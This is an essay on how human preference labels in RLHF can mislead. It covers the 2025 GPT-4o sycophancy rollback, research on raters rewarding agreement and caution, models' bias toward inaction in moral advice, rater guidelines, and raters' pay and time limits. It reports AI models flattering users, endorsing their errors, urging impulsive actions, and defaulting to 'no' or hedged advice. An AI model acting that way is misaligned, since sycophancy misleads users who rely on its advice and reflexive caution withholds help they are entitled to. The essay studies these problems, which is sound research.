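In April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It might have told the accountant to resign before Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

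OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

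The checks before release partly relied on the same kind of evidence, user approval, which is unlikely to reveal that a model has become sycophantic. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, and the results were good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it.

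OpenAI presents this as an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. Still, OpenAI had many other sources of evidence and let quick approval outweigh them. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus.

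### Whether preference labels favor agreement

Thumbs-up ratings come from users, often about a whole conversation. Pairwise labels show a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement.

Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public preference datasets. The preferred responses were more likely than the rejected ones to offer emotional validation and to phrase advice indirectly. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to suggest coping with a situation instead of changing it. The labels therefore show a clearer preference for a gentle manner than for agreement on substance. A rater with these tastes might prefer a warm response that advises a user to delay her plan over a curt one that congratulates her on it.

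Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to three larger datasets. They calculated how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, 8.6 points in votes from Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators were sampled across five countries to study differences in values. In all three, the two responses were most often equally agreeable.

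Part of the gap came from agreement that users deserved. In Anthropic's dataset, the gap was 15.1 points when users made valid claims about their own actions or work. A rater makes a good choice in preferring a response because it confirms that the accountant has read the farm's accounts carefully. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on many such choices may learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

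### How training can strengthen a slight bias

Even a weak preference for agreement in the labels can have a large effect on an assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In their idealised version of training, the assistant's new probability of giving a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. If all agreeing responses have one score and all dissenting responses have another, then:

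new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × (r_agree − r_dissent))

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the response that agrees with the accountant. The Bradley–Terry formula again converts this split into a reward difference of about 0.2. If the assistant originally agreed with people like her half the time, its odds of agreeing were 1. With β at 5, the odds become exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, so it agrees 73% of the time. With β at 10, it agrees 88% of the time.

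Training of this kind strengthens a tendency the model already has, so the result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With β at 10, an assistant that initially agreed only 1% of the time would agree about 7% of the time after training.

A few comparisons in which raters firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly enjoy it, because a reward model doesn't simply count wins. When β is small, the average of the log-odds determines which kind of response training favors. Suppose an agreeing response has a 55% chance of winning in each of nine pairs, but only a 5% chance in a tenth, where the user's plan is plainly disastrous. The average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so training would slightly favor dissent.

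Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the models gave higher average scores to responses that endorsed the error. As the researchers chose the highest-scoring response from more candidates, agreement with the error became more common on those questions but less common on the rest, so the reward reduced sycophancy on most questions. It might do so less often on questions like the accountant's, where there is no known answer to reward.

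Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of it. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage, in which models learn from example responses. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On Cheng and colleagues' measure, the one that includes personal advice, the models scored between 75% and 84% before preference training and between 74% and 88% after it. Some of the score on that measure reflects warmth.

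This is good evidence that preference labels don't cause all sycophancy, at least in small models. But larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example responses, so preference labels may have had an indirect influence that the study couldn't detect. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred responses scored slightly higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three model families. Even if a model's sycophancy didn't start with preference labels, a label that rewards agreement is poor evidence that the accountant should leave.

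### Flattered users and detached raters

When a response praises the accountant's courage, she is the one who feels better. A paid rater who reads the same praise gains nothing from it. This is a reason to expect less bias from paid raters than from users, and Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture. People tend to prefer responses that match their own beliefs, so agreement should have the greatest advantage when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. A separate rater often won't share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, but the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared offer some indirect evidence:

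| Dataset | Who chose | Gap for all claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Arena's users favored agreement most strongly where it was least deserved. As the stakes rose from low to high, their preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while in Anthropic's dataset it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. These differences are consistent with people rewarding agreement more when they have a personal stake. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and some of the narrower categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons. Across all claims, Anthropic's crowdworkers favored agreement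 slightly more than Arena's users did.

Having no personal stake doesn't make raters good at noticing sycophancy. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to read a stranger's post and three replies to it, one from each version of the model. The "friend" replies, which tended to endorse the writer's interpretation more, averaged 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness. The "therapist" replies averaged 2.78, close enough to count as equivalent under limits the researchers had set in advance. The raters neither rewarded nor penalised the extra endorsement.

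Lay raters often failed to recognize endorsement. Two clinically trained raters had agreed on 30 instances of it, and the majority of the lay raters identified only 18 (60%). This figure is rough, because the experts also found endorsement hard to judge and agreed only moderately about it. Still, it suggests that a paid rater comparing a warm warning with warm approval may not notice the most important difference between them.

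Detached raters may also reward validation because they share the accountant's taste for farm life, think an adviser should support a decision someone has already made, or misjudge how she feels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers reported in their own posts with those outsiders saw in them. Agreement ranged from about zero to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An outsider could easily read the accountant's message as confident when she was hoping someone would talk her out of her decision.

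Asking raters to put themselves in the user's place may help them understand the user, but it may also lead them to enjoy the compliments and so share some of the user's bias. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants had nothing at stake but were asked to imagine themselves as the person in the wrong. They rated approving responses higher, by at least as much as people discussing real conflicts did. The comparison is rough, because the imagined conflicts involved a single reply and the real ones a whole conversation. Anthropic's crowdworkers also chose responses as if they had written the requests themselves.

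A fairly simple experiment could measure how much of this bias paid raters have. Researchers would show them two equally warm responses, one that supports the accountant's decision and one that advises her to wait. Half of the raters would read that she has studied the farm's accounts, and half that she hasn't asked to see them. If raters preferred the supportive response only when she had studied the accounts, their labels would reflect whether she deserved the agreement. An equal preference in both cases would mean that they reward agreement whether or not she deserves it. Asking people who face such decisions to label the same pairs would show whether having a stake makes the bias worse.

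## Safe-seeming responses and compliance with guidelines

A response can also win without pleasing the user. One reply to the accountant might give points on both sides, say the decision depends on her circumstances, and suggest seeing a financial adviser. Another might simply tell her to keep her job. A rater may prefer either reply to one that recommends the farm, because the preferred reply seems safe or because the company's written instructions favor caution.

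### Three meanings of "safe"

A response is safe for the company when it is unlikely to bring complaints, lawsuits or bad publicity. If an assistant tells the accountant to resign and the farm fails, a newspaper can print the conversation. If it tells her to stay and she spends twenty dull years in the office, nobody is likely to write about it, even if she has lost more.

A choice is safe for the user when it is unlikely to lead to a serious loss. Keeping the job protects the accountant's salary and pension, but she could miss out on years she would have enjoyed more, and she could lose the farm if her sister can't run it alone. Those losses are harder to see in a short message, so a rater may treat the option with less financial risk as safer overall.

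People also call a choice safe when they mean the accountant can't go wrong with it, which is close to calling it good. But an option can be low-risk without being good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could score how well her next ten years would go. The office would score 55 whatever happened. If the farm has money in the bank, it has an even chance of scoring 90 or 40, an average of 65. If it is deep in debt, the chances are even between 60 and 20, an average of 40.

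A rater who looks only at the worst outcome prefers the office to either farm, because 55 is more than both 40 and 20. On average, though, the solvent farm is ten points better than the office and the indebted farm is fifteen points worse. The rater gives the same label in both cases, so the label doesn't show which farm the sister owns. A very cautious accountant might reasonably refuse even the solvent farm, since freedom from worry is part of what makes her life go well, but the rater would have to know that about her.

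| Response | Safe for the company? | Low-risk for the accountant? | What a win shows about which life is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends," with points on both sides | Yes | It leaves the choice open | Nothing |
| "See a financial adviser first" | Yes | Yes, apart from the fee | Nothing, though the adviser may find out whether she can afford the farm |
| "Keep the job" | Mostly | Financially, yes | Nothing, if raters chose it for its caution |

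A good adviser may hedge or refer someone to a specialist. An assistant that knows nothing about the farm's accounts should admit it, and a financial adviser can work out how much of her pension the accountant would lose. A preference for "Keep the job" is more likely to mislead than a preference for hedging or referral, because it looks like a judgment that the office would suit her better. Raters who chose it for its caution would have chosen it whether or not she would thrive on the farm.

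### Instructions that reward caution

Written instructions can require raters to favor caution. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to check that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, and it counted bad real-world advice as a kind of harm. When evaluating the finished models, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas such as therapy or legal and medical advice. A rater who considered resigning high-stakes and the leave response slightly riskier would have had to choose the hedged reply, however useful the leave response was.

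When OpenAI collected the training labels, it told raters to put helpfulness first. The same rater could therefore have marked the response that recommended leaving as better in training and the hedged response as better in the evaluation, without changing their mind about the farm.

InstructGPT's developers noticed that it sometimes answered a simple question by explaining that there was no single answer. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging in general. A written rule could plausibly make an assistant hedge in this way by influencing the raters' labels.

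### Labels that ignore safety

Labels don't always favor what seems safe. Developers have trained open chatbots such as Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3 on UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by a language model rather than people. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the answer with the highest overall score became the "chosen" one in each pair, and a random pick from the other three became the "rejected" one.

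For example, GPT-4 might have given an overall score of 8.5 to a reply that advised the accountant to leave, 8 to one that advised her to stay, 7 to one that hedged and 3 to one that broke off halfway. The reply advising her to leave would be the chosen one, and any of the others could be the rejected one. The label would be the same whether the rejected reply scored 8 or 3. None of GPT-4's four criteria covers whether the farm would be good for her.

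*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) compared the labels on 500 random pairs with the rankings of three other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained on a separate safety dataset matched them on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels reflect one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

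The figures are good evidence against a universal standard, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 sacrificed safety. The safety scorer matched 226 of the 500 labels, where guessing would match about 250, and a gap that large arises by chance about 3% of the time. If GPT-4 had regularly chosen the less safe answer, the scorer would have matched far fewer labels. Perhaps most pairs raised no safety issue, so the scorer was ranking two harmless answers almost arbitrarily. GPT-4 also had no safety criterion to apply. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) lists toxicity and privacy among the risks that the dataset does not address well.

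Safety scorers of this kind are generally meant to detect harmful content. A polite reply that tells the accountant to resign contains none, so it could score as well as one that tells her to stay. The 45.2% therefore concerns the safety of texts and doesn't show which option is low-risk or good for her.

### Advice to leave things as they are

Language models' advice on moral dilemmas often favors doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, endorsing inaction over action more often.

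One of the questions resembles the accountant's. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes it as a choice about whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. Four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on, as staying in the job does.

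The models also leaned towards answering "no". In everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the difference between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. An assistant with a strong bias of this kind might answer "no" both when the accountant asks whether to leave and when she asks whether to stay.

A model that advises the accountant to stay might favor the office, or it might favor inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, distinguish these possibilities by describing each dilemma twice, with the default reversed. For example, the accountant could ask whether to resign, or she could have already given notice and ask whether to withdraw it. A model that answers "no" to both questions advises her to stay in the office in one version and to leave for the farm in the other, so its answers don't reflect a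 consistent view of either life.

The eight models in the main test did this in between 6.3% and 55.0% of 218 dilemmas. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the larger Llama model did it in 11.0% of dilemmas and the smaller one in 49.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate, recommended *acting* in both versions of 22.7% of the dilemmas, so it was biased in the other direction. The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed. The average was about 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on random samples from the whole pool.

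Neither study traces the bias to preference labels. Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong biases and the untuned version did not, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. This is good evidence that something in the tuning causes the bias. But chatbot tuning usually combines example responses with preference training, and this comparison can't separate their effects. Yang and colleagues did separate them for sycophancy, by testing stage by stage. Lee and colleagues state that they did not examine how the bias changes during training.

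Even if labels don't cause the bias, they are unlikely to reveal it. Maier told Dolan that people's evaluations of responses are not enough to detect such biases, and the accountant's case suggests why. It is sensible to say "don't resign yet" while she still has her job and "don't back out now" once she has given notice, so raters could prefer each reply in its own comparison. They would notice the inconsistency only if they saw the two replies side by side, which they normally don't.

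### Advice to do more

Advice can also leave a person's commitments in place and add to them. For example, the original stay response suggested that the accountant keep her job and do her sister's books at weekends.

*People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) reports eight studies. In one, 240 participants advised imaginary people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. On average, participants suggested 2.8 things to start or do more of and 0.9 things to stop or do less of. In advice on two Reddit forums, the averages were 1.9 and 0.2. GPT-4o also suggested many more additions than removals.

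In the study most relevant to labels, 190 people rated ready-made advice on seven-point scales. They rated advice that only added activities 0.73 points higher for effectiveness than advice that only removed them, and 0.59 points higher for feasibility. Raters with the same taste would tend to mark additive responses as better, and a reward model would learn the pattern. But Barry and Adelina attribute GPT-4o's tendency to recommend adding activities to Reddit text in its training data, and did not test the model before and after preference training. Labels could reinforce the tendency, but these studies don't show that they do. The studies also don't show that adding is a mistake, since nobody measured whether the additive advice worked better.

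Participants suggested more additions than removals to strangers and ranked the additions as more beneficial. For a close friend, they suggested about as many of each and ranked the removals as more beneficial. Barry and Adelina suggest that people may know too little about a stranger to say what that person should give up. The accountant is a stranger to a paid rater, but a friend who has watched her work every weekend might see at once what she should drop.

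A bias towards adding and a bias towards inaction can favor the same response. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (2026) links the preference for addition to loss aversion and the idea that removing something threatens the status quo. Advice to keep the job and help at weekends leaves everything in place and adds a task. It may still be good advice, but a narrow win in pairwise comparisons would be weak evidence that it is.

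### What raters are supposed to contribute

Whether a rater is wrong to favor caution depends on the rater's job. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

In the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They should ask which response the company would prefer, and the company has no reason to keep a label it disagrees with.

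In the *evidence* model, raters help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. If the raters disagree with the designers, the designers have a reason to reconsider.

In the *authority* model, raters have some right to decide how the assistant behaves, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks they could have this right only if they were a random or representative group of the public, and that the company would probably also have to consent.

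The roles give different meanings to the split in which three raters preferred the leave response and two preferred the stay response:

| Model | Suitable raters | Suitable question | Meaning of a three-to-two split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Some raters have misread the policy |
| Evidence | People who know about farms, pensions and the accountant | Which option would be better for her? | Weak evidence for the farm |
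| Authority | A representative sample of the public | How should the assistant answer such questions? | The majority may settle the matter, without claiming to be correct |

Labels are informative about the value of the farm only under the evidence model, and only if the raters answer the right question. Coyne recommends this model when there is an independent fact or community standard to discover, and the extension or authority model when reasonable people persistently disagree and no such standard settles the matter.

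Part of the accountant's question is factual, such as her likely income on the farm and perhaps whether she would enjoy the work. But if the two lives are on a par, there is no further fact about which is better for raters to detect. A representative panel also has no obvious right to decide where she should live, though it might legitimately decide that assistants shouldn't tell people to resign.

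### OpenAI's raters and Anthropic's crowdworkers

Two early projects were near opposite ends of this range. InstructGPT's developers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", since they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Coyne treats this as a clear example of extension. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after testing, among other things, how often applicants agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. It used 75% agreement as a loose cut-off.

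Selecting raters for their agreement with the researchers makes sense if the raters' job is to stand in for the researchers. But as Rawls's precaution implies, the raters' later agreement is then no evidence that the researchers are right. A rater who matches the researchers' choices to keep the work also has the wrong kind of reason to prefer a response.

Coyne points out that OpenAI's instructions to check whether a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may still leave a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the community's standards. One rater might choose the hedged reply because OpenAI would presumably want it, and another might choose the leave response because they believe the farm would suit the accountant. The dataset would then record both choices in the same format, even though the raters were answering different questions.

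Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. Coyne quotes its researchers' decision, also in 2022, to let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement about which responses were better. It hoped variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne classifies this as evidence, although Anthropic also discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers in a chat channel, which made their judgments less independent.

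Anthropic's labels are more promising evidence about good lives, because its crowdworkers were freer to act on their own view of what the accountant needed. But that freedom didn't give them knowledge of her life, and they could interpret "helpful" differently. One might think a helpful reply gets her to make up her mind, and another that it keeps her solvent. The meaning of OpenAI's labels is somewhat clearer, but it is closer to which response OpenAI would prefer than to which would be good for her.

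### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction for many kinds of datasets. In *prescriptive* annotation, the guidelines set out one belief and annotators apply it. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues see uses for both but argue that dataset creators should choose one and document the choice.

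Content moderation is the standard case for the prescriptive approach, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses it as an example. A website that removes hateful posts needs to treat similar posts alike, even if its moderators disagree about what counts as hateful.

A prescriptive guideline for the accountant's question might require raters to prefer whichever response avoids recommending an irreversible decision. The labels would then show which response complied. In a descriptive project, raters would choose the response they thought was better, and the dataset would preserve their disagreement. Their views are more relevant to how she should live, though they are still only the opinions of strangers.

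*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guidelines they relied on for each item, so people who reuse a dataset often can't tell which labels came from which rule. If annotators did record this, a developer could set aside every label based on a rule about caution and see whether the remaining labels still favored the office.

### Raters outside their expertise

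Guidelines can also determine whether people who lack relevant knowledge give a label. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) summarises a TechCrunch report about GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate responses from Google's Gemini. The workers had been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. GlobalLogic then told them to stop skipping prompts that needed specialised knowledge, and instead to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise.

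If the accountant's message described a final-salary pension and an agricultural tenancy, a rater who understood neither could rate little except clarity, tone and general good sense. Google responded to the report by saying that raters also give valuable feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. That is a reasonable defence of the ratings as judgments of style, but it doesn't support using them as judgments about pensions or farms.

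Restoring the old rule would solve only part of the problem, because it depends on raters recognizing what they don't know. Most people can tell when they don't understand a piece of code, but far fewer would skip a question about whether to work with a sister, since nearly everyone has opinions about families and jobs.

### Why agreement can be misleading

Developers often check the quality of labels by measuring how often raters agree. Coyne argues that this check suits the extension model, and the evidence model when the question is factual, because raters then have a common standard. It doesn't suit a survey of people's values or an exercise of authority, where raters may disagree without making an error.

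Agreement can also come entirely from a shared rule. Suppose raters with no guidelines agree on 60% of comparisons about leaving a job. The company then tells them to always prefer the more cautious response, and agreement rises to 95%, although nobody has learned anything about the people who asked. If the company told another group to always prefer the bolder response, that group might also reach 95% and disagree with the cautious group almost every time. High agreement within each group would show that its members understood their instructions.

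Agreement between *independent* raters is much better evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, concerns judges who are each more likely to be right than wrong and whose errors are independent. The majority is then more reliable than a single judge, and its reliability grows with the size of the group. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of identifying the better option, the chance that at least three of them do so is:

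0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68

If 101 raters judge independently and each picks the better option 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead follow one rule that picks the better option 60% of the time, they will always agree, but the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Someone who judged the two groups by their agreement would therefore trust the one whose majority is less accurate.

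Rates of agreement are hard to interpret. For InstructGPT, raters who had passed OpenAI's screening agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time, so the screening was evidently not needed to reach that level. But these percentages don't show whether the raters agreed because of the instructions, because some responses were obviously bad, or because the raters had similar values.

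### When the guidelines are wiser than the raters

A defender of guidelines could reply that compliance improves the labels. Raters don't know the user and have little information, whereas the people who write the guidelines can consult careers advisers and read research on people who changed jobs. If they learn that people often regret joining a family business without seeing its accounts, they can tell raters to prefer responses that ask about the accounts. Raters who follow that guideline may well produce better labels than they would by trusting their first impressions.

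This is a good argument for having guidelines, but it doesn't make the labels evidence that the guidelines are right. The insight came from the designers and rests on the research and the advisers' experience. If ten thousand labels follow the rule about accounts, the company still has only the designers' judgment in favor of the rule. Rawls's condition of intuitiveness would also exclude those labels, because the raters were applying a rule.

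The same is true when a language model compares responses under a constitution. Coyne notes that the designers extend their own judgments by choosing the principles, and that the model interprets the words based on its training text.

Raters who follow a rule still add some information, because they have to decide whether it applies. For instance, they may have to judge whether the accountant has already seen the farm's accounts, and their labels are evidence about that. They may also notice that a rule produces absurd results in some cases, which would give the designers a reason to change it. But if they simply comply, their labels won't show this, so the company would have to let them depart from the rule or record an objection.

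Designers who defend a cautious guideline as wise also have to separate the user's interests from their own. A rule that raters should prefer responses that refer people to a financial adviser may protect the accountant's savings, the company's reputation, or both. The company is entitled to protect its reputation, and Coyne accepts that designers have a legitimate interest in how their assistants speak. But to show that the rule is good for users, the company would need evidence about users, such as whether people who saw an adviser were later glad of the decisions they made.

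Coyne also warns that a company can present labels as the independent judgments of its raters while controlling what they choose, so that responsibility for any harm seems to shift away from the company. Suppose the accountant stays in her job on an assistant's advice and later regrets it. If the company had told its raters to prefer cautious responses, it could not fairly defend the advice by saying that human raters preferred it.

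## Time limits, pay and answers formed on the spot

Even when instructions leave the choice open, raters need time to think and pay that doesn't reward rushing. Many raters say they have neither. Raters with plenty of time may still have no view on whether a stranger should join her sister's farm, and may form one only because the interface requires an answer.

### What raters report about time and pay

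The fullest recent account from the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The workers' jobs included rating search results, evaluating language models and moderating content, so only some of them compared AI responses.

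Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available. At that rate, someone who works 29 paid hours and waits another eight without pay earns about $11.75 an hour overall.

Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. The report's headline figure of 87% who regularly receive tasks they aren't trained for seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". In the same survey, 46% said they received such tasks several times a week or more.

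In interviews, one worker who checks facts for Google projects described having five minutes per task, under close monitoring. A former worker on the platform Outlier had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and the worker earned nothing for it. A rater at the contractor Telus said that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for five. Under rules like these, a rater who ran over the limit to look up how the accountant's pension works would lose pay for the extra time or for the whole task.

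AWU-CWA and TechEquity found their respondents through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The union also has a stake in the findings, and it used its press release, Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), to call on data workers to join its campaign. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to raters in general, but the interviews are good evidence that some projects have such rules.

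Press reports describe similar conditions. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that the contractor GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters for Google. Pay started at $16 an hour, with $20 or more for a group who usually had advanced degrees. *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* (Tangermann) summarises a 2025 Guardian investigation in which raters described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One rater felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

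Instructions sometimes allowed workers to judge responses quickly. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines for Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. The guidelines let workers rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, without performing "a rigorous fact check". One of Google's training examples was about the dose of a blood pressure drug.

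Google told the Guardian that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, hurried ratings of Gemini distort Google's evaluations rather than its training data. Google could then misjudge which version gives better advice and release the wrong one. Fraizer also describes a GlobalLogic rater whose work included writing instructions used to train Google's products. Google's reply covers only its own ratings, and other preference labels, such as those in HelpSteer3, were used directly to train reward models.

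### From a short timer to surface features

Suppose a company pays $1.25 for each comparison and expects it to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. A rater who decides in two minutes earns $37.50 an hour, and one who takes fifteen earns $5. If the accountant's message is 200 words long and each response is 300, reading all three takes more than three minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That leaves less than two of the five minutes to weigh the options and write a justification.

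In that time a rater can see which response is longer, better organised, warmer or more confident. The rater can't find out what annual training the asker's professional body requires, what small farms of this kind usually earn, or how people who made similar moves feel now. So the rater's choice will depend mostly on what is visible on the page.

If most raters answer quickly, the reward model learns to predict what people prefer at a glance. Payment per task may also lead careful raters to quit, because they earn less.

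*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, supports parts of this account. Flat payment per task encourages speed and leaves slower, more careful workers with very low hourly earnings. Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons, but long sessions without breaks lower agreement because tired people answer less consistently.

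A crossed design like the one described earlier could test whether time pressure has this effect when raters compare advice. Researchers would give some raters two minutes per pair and others twenty, then estimate separately for each group how much polish, agreeableness and the recommended option affect the labels. If the account is right, polish and agreeableness should matter more in the two-minute group, and the recommended option less.

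### Answers without an opinion

Raters may also have no preference for the label to record. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's preferences and much less into checking that the responses they collect are preferences at all. The paper draws on two ideas from the study of surveys and decisions.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers on several political issues barely predicted their answers to the same questions later. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Raters have a further motive to answer because the task pays only if they do.

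A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on whatever the question draws attention to. The psychologist Paul Slovic named the idea. Part of the evidence for it is that people sometimes choose one option but give the other a higher numerical rating. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which describe the same facts.

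If the first response a rater reads opens with the accountant's pension, the rater may think mainly about security and choose the stay response. If it opens with her sister, the rater may think about loyalty and choose the leave response. The rater cares about both, so the label still reflects something the rater values, but the same rater might have chosen the other response on another day.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some unstable preferences are still informative. Someone who picks the leave response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and they think it can be reasonable to train a model on that. The difficulty is that a single label can't distinguish a weak preference from a coin toss. Suppose three groups of 100 raters compare the accountant's two responses, and then compare them again a month later:

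| Group | Share choosing "leave" | Share making the same choice again |
|---|---|---|
| 60 firmly prefer "leave" and 40 firmly prefer "stay" | 60% | 100% |
| All 100 waver, each choosing "leave" 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| 20 firmly prefer "leave" and 80 choose at random | 60% | 60% |

The 52% is the chance that a wavering rater gives the same answer twice, which is 0.6² for "leave" plus 0.4² for "stay". In the last group, the 20 firm raters repeat their answers, and half of the other 80 do so by chance. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three groups the same difference in score, ln(60/40), or about 0.4, although the first group disagrees about how to live, the second is undecided, and most of the third has no opinion to report.

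Repeating some comparisons is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend an "unsure" button that raters can press without penalty.

Passing such a test doesn't make a label valid. Raters who understand "helpful" differently can each be perfectly consistent, and so can a rater who always picks the response that favors the countryside.

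### The same people asked twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score their responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. The researchers compared the scores that one person gave to two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

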